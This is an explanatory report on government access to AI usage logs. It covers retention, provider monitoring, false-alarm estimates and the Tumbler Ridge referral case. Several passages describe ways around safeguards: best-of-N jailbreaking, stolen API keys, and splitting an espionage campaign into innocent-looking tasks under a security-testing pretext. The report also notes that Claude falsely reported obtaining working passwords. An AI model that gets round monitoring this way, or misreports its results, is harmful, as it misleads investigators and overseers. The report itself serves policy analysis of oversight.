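# Government access to AI usage logs for detecting dangerous misuse

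## What AI usage logs contain and how a government can reach them

AI usage logs are the records that providers, the companies that run AI models, keep of how people use those models. A log usually holds the user's prompts, the model's outputs, account details, times of use and a record of any tools the model used. Providers keep logs to run and improve the service and to catch customers who break the rules. Governments can obtain parts of these logs in several ways, from a tip that a provider volunteers to a continuing arrangement that lets an agency search the records itself.

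Someone who plans an attack and asks a chatbot for help may leave the first trace of the plan in the provider's logs, weeks before buying materials or telling another person. The same logs hold the private thoughts of millions of people who are not planning attacks. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) describes people confiding health symptoms, legal strategies and family crises to chatbots, and cites research in which people disclosed intimate matters to a chatbot at least as readily as to another person. A government looking for attackers has to search these people's records too. Whether it should, and on what terms, depends partly on what the records contain and how long providers keep them.

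### What a log records

When a person chats on a website or a phone, the record includes much more than the text of the conversation. Christakis lists uploaded files and images, voice recordings, device and browser identifiers, the IP address, a rough location and timestamps. He adds "memory", meaning the facts and inferred preferences that a service stores to shape later answers, and the safety scores that the provider's own detection systems attach. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports on a meeting where Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT, a US digital-rights group, said that people sometimes tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine.

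Business customers mostly reach a model through an API, the interface through which other software sends requests to it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that identity checks at this level have to handle huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by programs. A travel company that builds a booking assistant may appear in the provider's log as a single account covering all its customers' questions. The provider may then see that a dangerous question came through the booking assistant without knowing who typed it. The travel company may know, because developers can keep their own logs. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes developer-owned logs for its Gemini models that run from the user's request to the model's response and are separate from anything Google holds for abuse monitoring. An investigator trying to identify the user might need both the provider's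 logs and the developer's.

Logs can contain even more when people use agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. According to Abdalla, an agent connected to email, workplace messaging or a browser may have access to private correspondence, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials, and users do not always know how much it can access. When a ChatGPT conversation draws on a connected app, OpenAI stores the app data for as long as it stores the conversation. Disconnecting the app stops future access but does not delete the data already stored. Some of that data will belong to other people, such as a colleague who wrote an email and may never have opened an account with the provider.

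### How long the records last

A government can only get data that a company keeps, and Abdalla adds that the company must store it in a way that links it to a particular user. Retention rules therefore limit what a government can get through any form of access, and they differ by product even within one company.

In consumer services, the user has most of the control over how long data is kept. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, archiving a chat does not change how long it is kept, and deleting a chat does not delete files the user saved separately. OpenAI has separate rules for its API. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers consumers who use Claude, and its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* covers businesses. Google sets a default for the Gemini app, its *Abuse monitoring* covers developers who use the Gemini API, and separate terms apply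 to Google Cloud customers.

| Service | Ordinary retention of prompts and outputs | Rule for abuse monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Temporary chats: a copy for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI: API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs; some features store data until deletion | Approved customers can keep their content out of these logs |
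| Anthropic: Claude for consumers | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Flagged chats up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 years |
| Anthropic: Claude API | Up to 30 days | Same periods for flagged content |
| Google: Gemini app | 18 months by default; the user can change this | Some chats go to human reviewers |
| Google: Gemini API | 55 days | Staff review of projects with repeated suspicious activity |
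| Google: Google Cloud | Up to 30 days for the models it classes as frontier or "Advanced AI" | Other models: suspicious prompts only, up to 90 days |

Anthropic can keep flagged material for almost two years longer than ordinary API traffic. After 30 days, the API log contains very little except what the classifiers flagged, so the records of a person who planned carefully enough to avoid a flag are probably gone. Police who have already identified an account can ask for its data to be preserved before it is deleted. OpenAI's policy on government requests (2025) says the company will preserve a user's data for 90 days when US authorities make a valid request, and for another 90 if they renew it.

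Some records kept for years are of little use for identifying users. Anthropic may keep consumers' chats for up to five years if they agree to model training, but in de-identified form. Google kept Gemini chats for up to three years if human reviewers had read them, even after the user deleted them, and stored them separately from the user's account (Google, 2025).

### What the log does not hold

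Deleted chats are the most familiar gap in usage logs, but a court can require a company to keep them. In 2025, the court hearing the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve deleted and temporary chats. VentureBeat reported that users who discovered this were angry. OpenAI's obligation ended on 26 September 2025.

A larger gap comes from zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible API customers that the company keeps neither after processing a request. OpenAI still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. Its API features for agents and for stored conversations do not qualify. It also reserves the right to withdraw the term from particular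 customers for particular models, after written notice, where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Google similarly exempts companies that have signed a master agreement with Google Cloud, by default, from prompt logging on its ordinary models and from human review on its frontier ones.

Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its strongest models in June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models and sets a minimum retention period of 30 days on every platform that offers them. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the reason is that some attacks only become visible across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Each variation may look like an isolated bad question, so a provider that deletes every exchange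 immediately cannot see the pattern.

Banks, hospitals and law firms found the new rule hard to accept, and both companies have since moved towards a compromise in which the customer can hold the log. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, describes automated monitoring of a rolling window of traffic stored in the customer's cloud account. Flags go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can again have zero retention on the three covered models that are generally available. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, gives OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. Where these systems are in use, a government that wants the text will mostly have to ask the customer for it. Anthropic already asks agencies to go to the customer first where possible.

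This gap carries some risk even though the customers concerned are large and identifiable. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers, which are difficult to detect without monitoring the traffic.

Anyone can avoid provider logging without a contract by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and running it on their own machine, where no provider sees the prompts. Ansari, who rated twenty ways of governing AI models in use, treats local use as a limit on what monitoring by commercial providers can cover. He also finds that these methods are ready only against users of low to medium capability, and only if the company serving the model cooperates. Log searches will therefore catch careless people more reliably than well-prepared ones, but they still have value because careless people can also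 do serious harm.

### How providers monitor their users now

Providers already search their own logs, and a government that wants access would be joining a process that is under way.

Detection begins with classifiers, programs that score an exchange for signs of a particular kind of harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes using versions of Claude as classifiers, with several running at once during a conversation. OpenAI combines classifiers with blocklists, reasoning models and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. The software handles many cases alone. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, it usually warns the user or blocks the answer. Anthropic can also add instructions mid-conversation to steer the model's reply.

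A worrying result produces a flag, an automatic mark on a conversation or account that may break the provider's rules. Some flags are based on more than one interaction. To find cyber misuse, for example, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can expose an account whose requests look innocent individually.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained human reviewers who read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can then dismiss the case, escalate it or find a violation. For its covered models, Anthropic allows only a small group of approved staff to do this reading and records every access in a log that they cannot alter. Christakis compared five chatbot services and found that all of them reserve the right to have humans read conversations, but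 only Gemini warned users of this in the interface.

A confirmed violation can lead to a ban, though Google may first contact the developer, limit usage or suspend access. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 succeeded. The bans cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, so the total is not a count of dangerous users. Few banned users appealed, so the appeal success rate of just over 10% is not an error rate for all bans.

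The last step is referral, in which the provider itself decides to pass a case to the authorities. OpenAI investigates a small subset of cases more deeply, using structured risk criteria, and notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It keeps the criteria flexible because a user may never mention the target, means or date of an attack, and both real referrals and failures to refer have tested this approach.

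### Five forms of government access

Governments can get access in five main ways, listed here from the narrowest reach to the widest. The examples are invented and involve a plot against a town's water plant.

1. A voluntary referral is a provider's own decision to pass a case to the authorities. A reviewer reads a user's questions about silencing the alarms at the plant, and the provider calls the police although no law obliges it to.
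2. A reporting duty is a legal obligation on providers to report defined cases to the authorities. The legislature has put planned attacks on water supplies on the list, so the provider must report the same user within a day, whatever its reviewers would have preferred.
3. An order for a named account compels a provider to hand over the records of a person or account that investigators have already identified. Police suspect an engineer whom the plant dismissed, and a judge signs a warrant for his chats from March to May.
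4. A reverse prompt search is a demand to identify whoever entered a given prompt, when investigators have no suspect. The plant receives an oddly worded threat, and police require the provider to name every account that asked a model to draft that wording.
5. Standing access is a continuing arrangement under which an agency receives or searches logs without a new court order for each person. Every night the agency runs a list of phrases about water-plant controls against all of a provider's conversations, and its analysts read the matches.

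Reach means how many people's records are searched or disclosed for the authorities, and how far the authorities choose those people themselves. Under a referral or a reporting duty, the provider selects the cases and the authorities see only those. A warrant for a named account exposes one person's record, though that record may be extensive. A reverse prompt search may return a single name, but the provider has to search every user's conversations to find it. Under standing access, the agency writes the queries itself and can later change them.

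US law already requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports between January and June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Over the same six months, governments sent the company 146 requests for the content of conversations, 620 for other account data and 28 emergency requests. A broadly defined reporting duty could bring far more people to the authorities' attention than warrants ever have.

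Orders for named accounts are the best-documented form of government access. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent before the company gives content to US law enforcement, but a subpoena can be enough for other account data. The request must identify the account unambiguously and state a time period. OpenAI tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, the company may disclose data without legal process. It seems to do so sparingly. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. Over the same six months, it disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content, and Anthropic received two content requests.

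Reverse prompt searches, which seek to identify who wrote a known prompt, have started to appear. Abdalla discusses a US child safety investigation in which a ChatGPT user, chatting anonymously with an undercover federal officer, shared some of his prompts. The government then sought the identity of the person who had written them. She considers the demand appropriately scoped but warns that others could misuse the technique without safeguards. A search for a long, unusual prompt may identify a single account, while a search for a common question about a chemical could identify students, journalists and worried parents.

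AI providers have published no comparable record of standing access. OpenAI's policy is designed for single requests, each with a named official and a stated time period. The closest examples come from outside AI, in US access to international payment messages and US collection of foreigners' communications from technology companies. The five forms of access differ in their legal basis and in how much data has to leave the provider. Some search techniques can reduce that amount.

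### Testing models before release

Governments also seek access to AI models themselves, which is easily confused with access to logs. In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, told an audience, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* lists what he might have meant: using a model through a company's service, running a copy inside a government system, or getting access to one to test the security of classified networks. None of these requires access to other users' conversations.

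His remarks came as the NSA was helping to carry out an executive order of June 2026. Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The civilian counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can find out what the model can do. The testers write the prompts themselves. The agreements also provide for assessment after release, which likewise covers the model's abilities and not what the public has asked it.

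## Deciding what to look for and estimating the false alarms

A government that wants to search usage logs must decide what it is looking for before it asks for access. "Dangerous misuse" is too broad a target. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. They include espionage, propaganda, surveillance of dissidents, dating-app fraud, toxin research, drone software and competitors copying Anthropic's models, but few of these would justify reading strangers' conversations.

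Whoever drafts the definition of the target has to name the harm, set how large it must be and describe the conduct that counts as preparing for it, because otherwise nobody can count the mistakes. A flag on an ordinary virologist is a false alarm if the target is people planning to release a virus, but it is correct if the target is anyone who works on dangerous viruses. Under the broader definition, the agency can report an excellent hit rate without having found any attackers.

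Three targets are serious enough to consider: biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and planned violence by individuals. The choice of target determines which records an agency needs. It can learn a good deal about a hacking campaign from request times and tool use, but to spot someone planning a shooting, it would have to read what the person wrote.

### Biological and chemical weapons

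A person working towards a biological weapon would probably use a model much as other biologists do, to plan experiments, analyse data and write up results. All five biological cases that Anthropic describes look like this. In May 2026 one of its classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application to study chikungunya, a virus that causes fever and severe pain. The applicants wanted to find mutations that help the virus spread and escape the immune system. Such work can lead to vaccines, so the scientific content alone could not have shown whether the purpose was harmful. Anthropic's investigators worried more once they saw that the applicants, apparently civilians, planned to do the work at a military research institute.

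Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest, and Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical. A third user had a strong model draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and the classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two of the five cases involved toxins and were the closest to chemical weapons. Both researchers described largely medical goals, and the classifier mostly didn't block them because Anthropic designed it to keep novices away from known weapons. One of the two told Claude to keep the toxin's identity vague in progress reports.

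Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. They may not have known what their work was for. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Some users openly state a malicious purpose, but Anthropic regards that as a sign that they are not very sophisticated.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search of every biologist's account would turn up a much larger share of harmless work, because it would not start from a list of worrying institutions.

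The argument for targeting biology anyway is that the harm could be so large. Bird flu has killed roughly half the people with confirmed infections, and almost nobody is immune to it. A strain that spread easily between people could kill far more people than any hacker or gunman could. Laboratory work is also slow, which leaves time to act on a warning.

### Large cyberattacks

Hackers can leave a fuller record, because the model now does much of the hacking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

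The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. Software they had built around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, split the rest into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes.

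Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and authorities. Claude had also falsely reported some successes, such as obtaining passwords that did not work, so an investigator who believed the log would have overestimated the damage.

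Penetration testing, in which companies pay specialists to break into their systems, is the lawful counterpart of cyber misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for what distinguishes the worst offenders among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. They then scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

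The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The Chinese campaign scored 100 but used 30 techniques, about the same number as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. The best single marker was lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, a modest difference on which to base a search.

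Because the three parts are added together, an account can score highly without any sign of malice. Guru and colleagues chose this deliberately, and give the example of a beginner who accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. A provider's safety team would want to see that account, but for the police it would be a false alarm. An agency that used a provider's scores would therefore also be adopting the provider's definition of what to look for.

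Stolen credentials can lead investigators to the wrong person. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only other customers' stolen API keys. A warrant for the account holder's records would first have led to a victim of the theft, whose own requests were mixed in with the activist's.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, reached systems at one airline that held tens of millions of passenger records. In another case, they went from one stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An agency that searched logs every night would often be too late to stop attacks this fast, whereas a provider can block a request as it arrives.

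### Planned violence by individuals

Someone planning a shooting may write things that a virologist or a hacker would have no reason to write, such as a name, a grievance or a date. A log can then show intent more plainly than it does for the other two targets. But novelists, people playing violent games, abuse victims and people with fantasies they will never act on write similar things, and a real attacker may write nothing of the kind.

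Public evidence on planned violence by individuals as a detection target is thin. Anthropic sorts its 2026 cases into seven areas, and this is not one of them. One school shooting has already raised questions about how providers handle users who may be planning violence, but one case is not enough to estimate how often worrying conversations lead to attacks.

An attack would usually kill far fewer people than a pandemic, but the police can often reach the person planning it, and a visit or a call to the family may be enough to prevent it. Referral suits this target better than a search for violent language across all accounts, which would mostly find people who need no police attention.

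### What one provider cannot see

The largest numbers in the providers' reports concern a commercial offence, the covert distillation of a competitor's model. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and developers routinely do it with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later attributed a campaign of over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. OpenAI found more than 15,000 accounts involved in a similar effort, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

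Cases of model copying, which is not one of the three targets, show how poorly accounts correspond to people. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes a single network of more than 20,000 accounts, whose operators mixed copying with unrelated requests to hide the pattern. Conversely, the orthopoxvirus application came through one account that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, so an order for that account's records would have exposed all of them.

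A provider's logs can also include requests from people who were using a competitor's service. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, apparently without telling them. One customer, an engineer working for a large Chinese state-owned company, revealed internal code and passwords while believing that another model was answering.

A provider's logs can omit most of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that attackers combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. Sometimes the provider needs someone else to tell it where to look. The investigation of a fraud ring in Cambodia described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp.

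Even an investigator who can see the whole operation may struggle to tell which participants know what they are part of. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. Its local employees appear to have done honest research without knowing who ran the centre. Anyone tracing the operation from its documents could easily mistake these employees for conspirators.

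Google has a wider view because it also investigates break-ins for clients, and its May 2026 report drew on that work as well as on Gemini. The report described the first zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker, that Google believes a criminal group developed with AI. The group had planned to use it on a large scale. The November follow-up, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), likewise covers misuse of Gemini and other companies' tools. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) warned that attackers are shifting to autonomous attacks.

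### What a government could add

An intelligence agency may know that a certain laboratory works for a weapons programme, or that a foreign service uses a certain internet address. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) discusses how restricted information, such as undisclosed software flaws and non-public data on pathogens, could make AI models more capable. Such information could also help officials interpret a log. A question about an undisclosed flaw might look routine to a provider's staff but alarming to an official who knew of it.

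Governments can also connect activity at several companies. The NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, did this in an advisory on distillation involving six companies. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies traced requests through the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, resellers and grey-market services. They also documented attempts to switch routes automatically after a block. A single provider would have had trouble making all these connections from its own records, although companies do make some themselves, as when WhatsApp tipped off OpenAI.

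Providers can close accounts, but only the state can arrest people. Just Security notes that the networks replaced banned accounts within hours, and the operator of the platform behind the chikungunya application was back within days. But arrest helps only when the police can reach the offender. Anthropic identified two operators of another espionage campaign, which targeted roughly fifty organisations, as students at a Chinese university, and Just Security considers US indictments of people in China difficult to enforce. Arrest may be the most valuable thing a government can offer against a would-be attacker in its own country.

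No agency can recover text that a provider never stored. The chikungunya platform, for example, sent its customers' requests through a service with zero data retention. A security clearance also helps little in interpreting an ambiguous grant application if the secret files contain nothing about the applicant.

A government can provide most of its help without holding the logs. An agency can give a provider a list of suspicious addresses, and the provider can search its own records. According to Just Security, OpenAI has proposed intelligence sharing as one measure against distillation. Police do need evidence to make an arrest, but only evidence about the suspect. The main obstacle is secrecy, since an agency may refuse to share a list that would reveal its sources.

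### How many flags would be wrong

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 100 belong to people preparing the harm the government wants to prevent. The base rate, the share of accounts that are dangerous, is one in 100,000. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90% of the dangerous accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented for illustration.

- True flags: 100 × 0.90 = 90
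- False flags: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless account in a thousand, but there are almost 10 million harmless accounts, so it produces almost 10,000 false flags.

Trained reviewers now read every flagged account. They keep 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

- True flags after review: 90 × 0.95 ≈ 86
- False flags after review: 10,000 × 0.01 ≈ 100

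About 186 accounts remain, and more than half of them are harmless. The search has missed another 14 dangerous accounts. If each review takes half an hour, the reviewers have spent about 5,000 hours, or roughly three working years, on one search.

Working in odds gives the same result and makes each stage's contribution easier to see. The odds that a given account is dangerous start at 1 to 99,999. The classifier is 900 times as likely to flag a dangerous account as a harmless one (0.90 ÷ 0.001), so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 111. The reviewers are 95 times as likely to keep a true flag as a false one (0.95 ÷ 0.01), which raises the odds to about 95 to 111, a probability of 46%.

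The result depends heavily on two assumptions, that 100 users are dangerous and that the reviewers do not repeat the classifier's mistakes.

| Assumptions | True flags left | False flags left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| 10 dangerous accounts instead of 100 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Reviewers repeat some of the classifier's mistakes | 86 | 590 | 13% |
| Both changes | 9 | 590 | 1% |

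Nobody knows the real base rate. For people building biological weapons, even ten in 10 million may be far too high. A lower base rate barely changes the number of false alarms, because almost all users are harmless either way, but it leaves fewer real cases among the users flagged.

The figure of 590 false flags assumes that 1,000 of the 10,000 original false flags fall on people whose lawful work looks dangerous, such as virologists and penetration testers. It also assumes that the features that misled the classifier mislead the reviewers, who wrongly keep half of these flags (500) but only 1% of the other 9,000 (90). A second AI model that reads the same conversation may well share the first one's mistakes. A reviewer who can check whether the laboratory exists, or whether a client hired the tester, has a better chance of catching those mistakes, but this means collecting more information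 about people who are mostly innocent.

Starting from a lead reduces false flags by shrinking the group to be searched. If an agency's information let the provider search only 10,000 accounts, ten of them dangerous, the same classifier would produce nine true flags and ten false ones before any human review. This estimate is too optimistic, because people selected for resembling attackers will trigger false flags more often than the general public. If the false-positive rate in this group were 1%, there would be about 100 false flags for the nine true ones. That is still far fewer than the 10,000 false flags from searching everyone, and this reduction is the best argument for starting with a lead and leaving other people's records alone.

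How many false alarms a government should accept depends on what happens to the people wrongly flagged. An analyst who checks a public register and closes the file does little harm, but a hundred armed raids on innocent households would be intolerable. Repeating the search every month would also keep adding false alarms, even if nobody new was planning an attack.

### Published error rates

The providers' threat reports contain little that could replace the invented numbers. Guru and colleagues studied only accounts that Anthropic had banned and that had enough detail to analyse. Their data therefore leave out the harmless users reviewers cleared and the attackers Anthropic missed.

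The closest published figures come from classifiers that block dangerous answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic system that screens prompts and outputs for help with weapons. In automated tests, the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports that a later version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

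The 0.1% in the example lies between these two rates. If they applied to accounts, 10 million accounts would produce about 38,000 false flags at the higher rate and 5,000 at the lower one. But the rates describe traffic, and one account can generate a lot of it. Suppose that every harmless exchange has a 0.05% chance of a false flag, independently of the others. A user with 100 exchanges then has almost a 5% chance of at least one flag, and 10 million such users would produce nearly 490,000 flagged accounts. The true number would probably be lower, because false flags tend to fall repeatedly on the same people, such as toxicologists.

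The catch rates need similar caution, because researchers measured them on jailbreak attempts that they had created or commissioned. The rates may not hold for a patient user who asks only ordinary-looking questions, like most of the biologists in Anthropic's cases. A government should ask for tests on such users before it relies on a figure like 90%.

### Whether offenders would switch to open-weight models

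Open-weight models leave no record with any provider, but switching to one means accepting a less capable model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models in December 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a wider gap of six to seven months for hacking. A hacker who can wait half a year can therefore expect to privately run a model close to today's best public one. The gap matters less to someone planning a shooting, who does not need the best model, or any model.

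Skilled users may narrow the gap further. Goemans and colleagues explain that a weaker model can partly catch up by doing more computation per answer. They cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the small units of text that models process. Once someone has worked out how to make the software that attackers build around a model, others can also copy it easily. Restricting open-weight models would not necessarily solve the problem. Ansari reviews an argument that such restrictions only move the risk elsewhere unless governments also control the hardware.

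Many offenders nevertheless stay with commercial models, even when providers block or ban them. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned to Claude after being banned, and criminals stole API keys to use it. Anthropic also saw employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, give up on copying the hacking abilities of Anthropic's best-protected public model. They switched to an older Claude model and to another US company's best model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Both choices still left records with a US provider. One China-based user who was building software to jam radar ran a private model alongside Claude.

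This evidence is weaker than it looks, because providers only see the people who stay. A person who moved everything to a private computer would disappear from the logs and the threat reports. These offenders were also reacting to blocks and bans, but a public announcement that the state was searching logs might drive more people away, including harmless users who value their privacy.

Displacement would also increase the share of flags that are false. If half of the 100 dangerous users in the example left and the harmless ones stayed, the search would produce about 43 true flags and the same 100 false ones, so the share of correct flags would fall from 46% to 30%. Patient and technically skilled users would be the most likely to leave, which is a particular problem for a search aimed at biological weapons.

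## Choosing between voluntary referral and a duty to report

Flagging a dangerous user cannot prevent an attack if the provider tells no one outside the company. Except in a few areas such as child abuse, providers in the US and Canada choose whether to tell the police about a dangerous user, and legislators in both countries are considering whether to make reporting mandatory. A duty to report would change little if providers are failing to notice dangerous users, but it could save lives if they notice and stay silent, provided that reports about harmless people do not overwhelm the police.

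### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, says the conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, says human reviewers then considered whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police.

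Owen and Hayes (2026) told Canadian ministers in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that OpenAI staff had debated whether to refer the case to the police. Roughly a dozen employees read the chats and some wanted to call the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, a US law firm that is publicly pressing the company over the case. OpenAI's rule for referrals required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and its leaders decided that the chats did not meet it. The company banned the account and did not contact the police.

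On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI met provincial officials the next day, as arranged before the attack, and the province says the company did not mention that it had flagged her account. OpenAI later contacted the RCMP, Canada's national police. Once the shooter's name was public, the company discovered that she had opened a second account after the ban.

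In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary said OpenAI had adopted its current, looser criteria some months earlier and would have referred the June 2025 account to police under them. O'Leary also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds that trigger automated flags. The claim about the June 2025 account is hard to evaluate because OpenAI has not said how many other accounts from that month it would also have referred under the looser criteria.

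Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had meanwhile threatened a law requiring reports to the police. He told BetaKit that he did not expect such a law to stifle innovation (*OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*). The government introduced a bill in June, and on 21 September British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. The province wants damages and a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. It alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who had recommended contacting the police. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) traces this claim to whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

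The text of the chats might settle whether the decision was reasonable, but OpenAI has refused to give it to the provincial government, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). The company is also contesting the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026). Even without the text, this is the clearest known case of under-reporting, because the monitoring worked and people read the result, but they did not pass the warning on.

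### Missed warnings and false alarms

A duty to report known dangers would not have led OpenAI to report Matthew Livelsberger, because nobody at the company knew of the danger. Livelsberger, a US soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025. Five days earlier he had asked ChatGPT how much of an explosive called Tannerite he could legally buy and what calibre of gun would set it off. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a reprinted New York Times article, reports that an OpenAI investigator found these chats only by checking after the police had named him. OpenAI then set up an internal alert channel called AutoInvestigator, which later flagged Van Rootselaar.

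A shooting at Florida State University killed two people in April 2025. Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of facilitating it, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. The accusation concerns the help ChatGPT allegedly gave the gunman. The case would be evidence of under-reporting only if OpenAI had noticed him beforehand, and a reporting duty would not change the answers ChatGPT gives later users.

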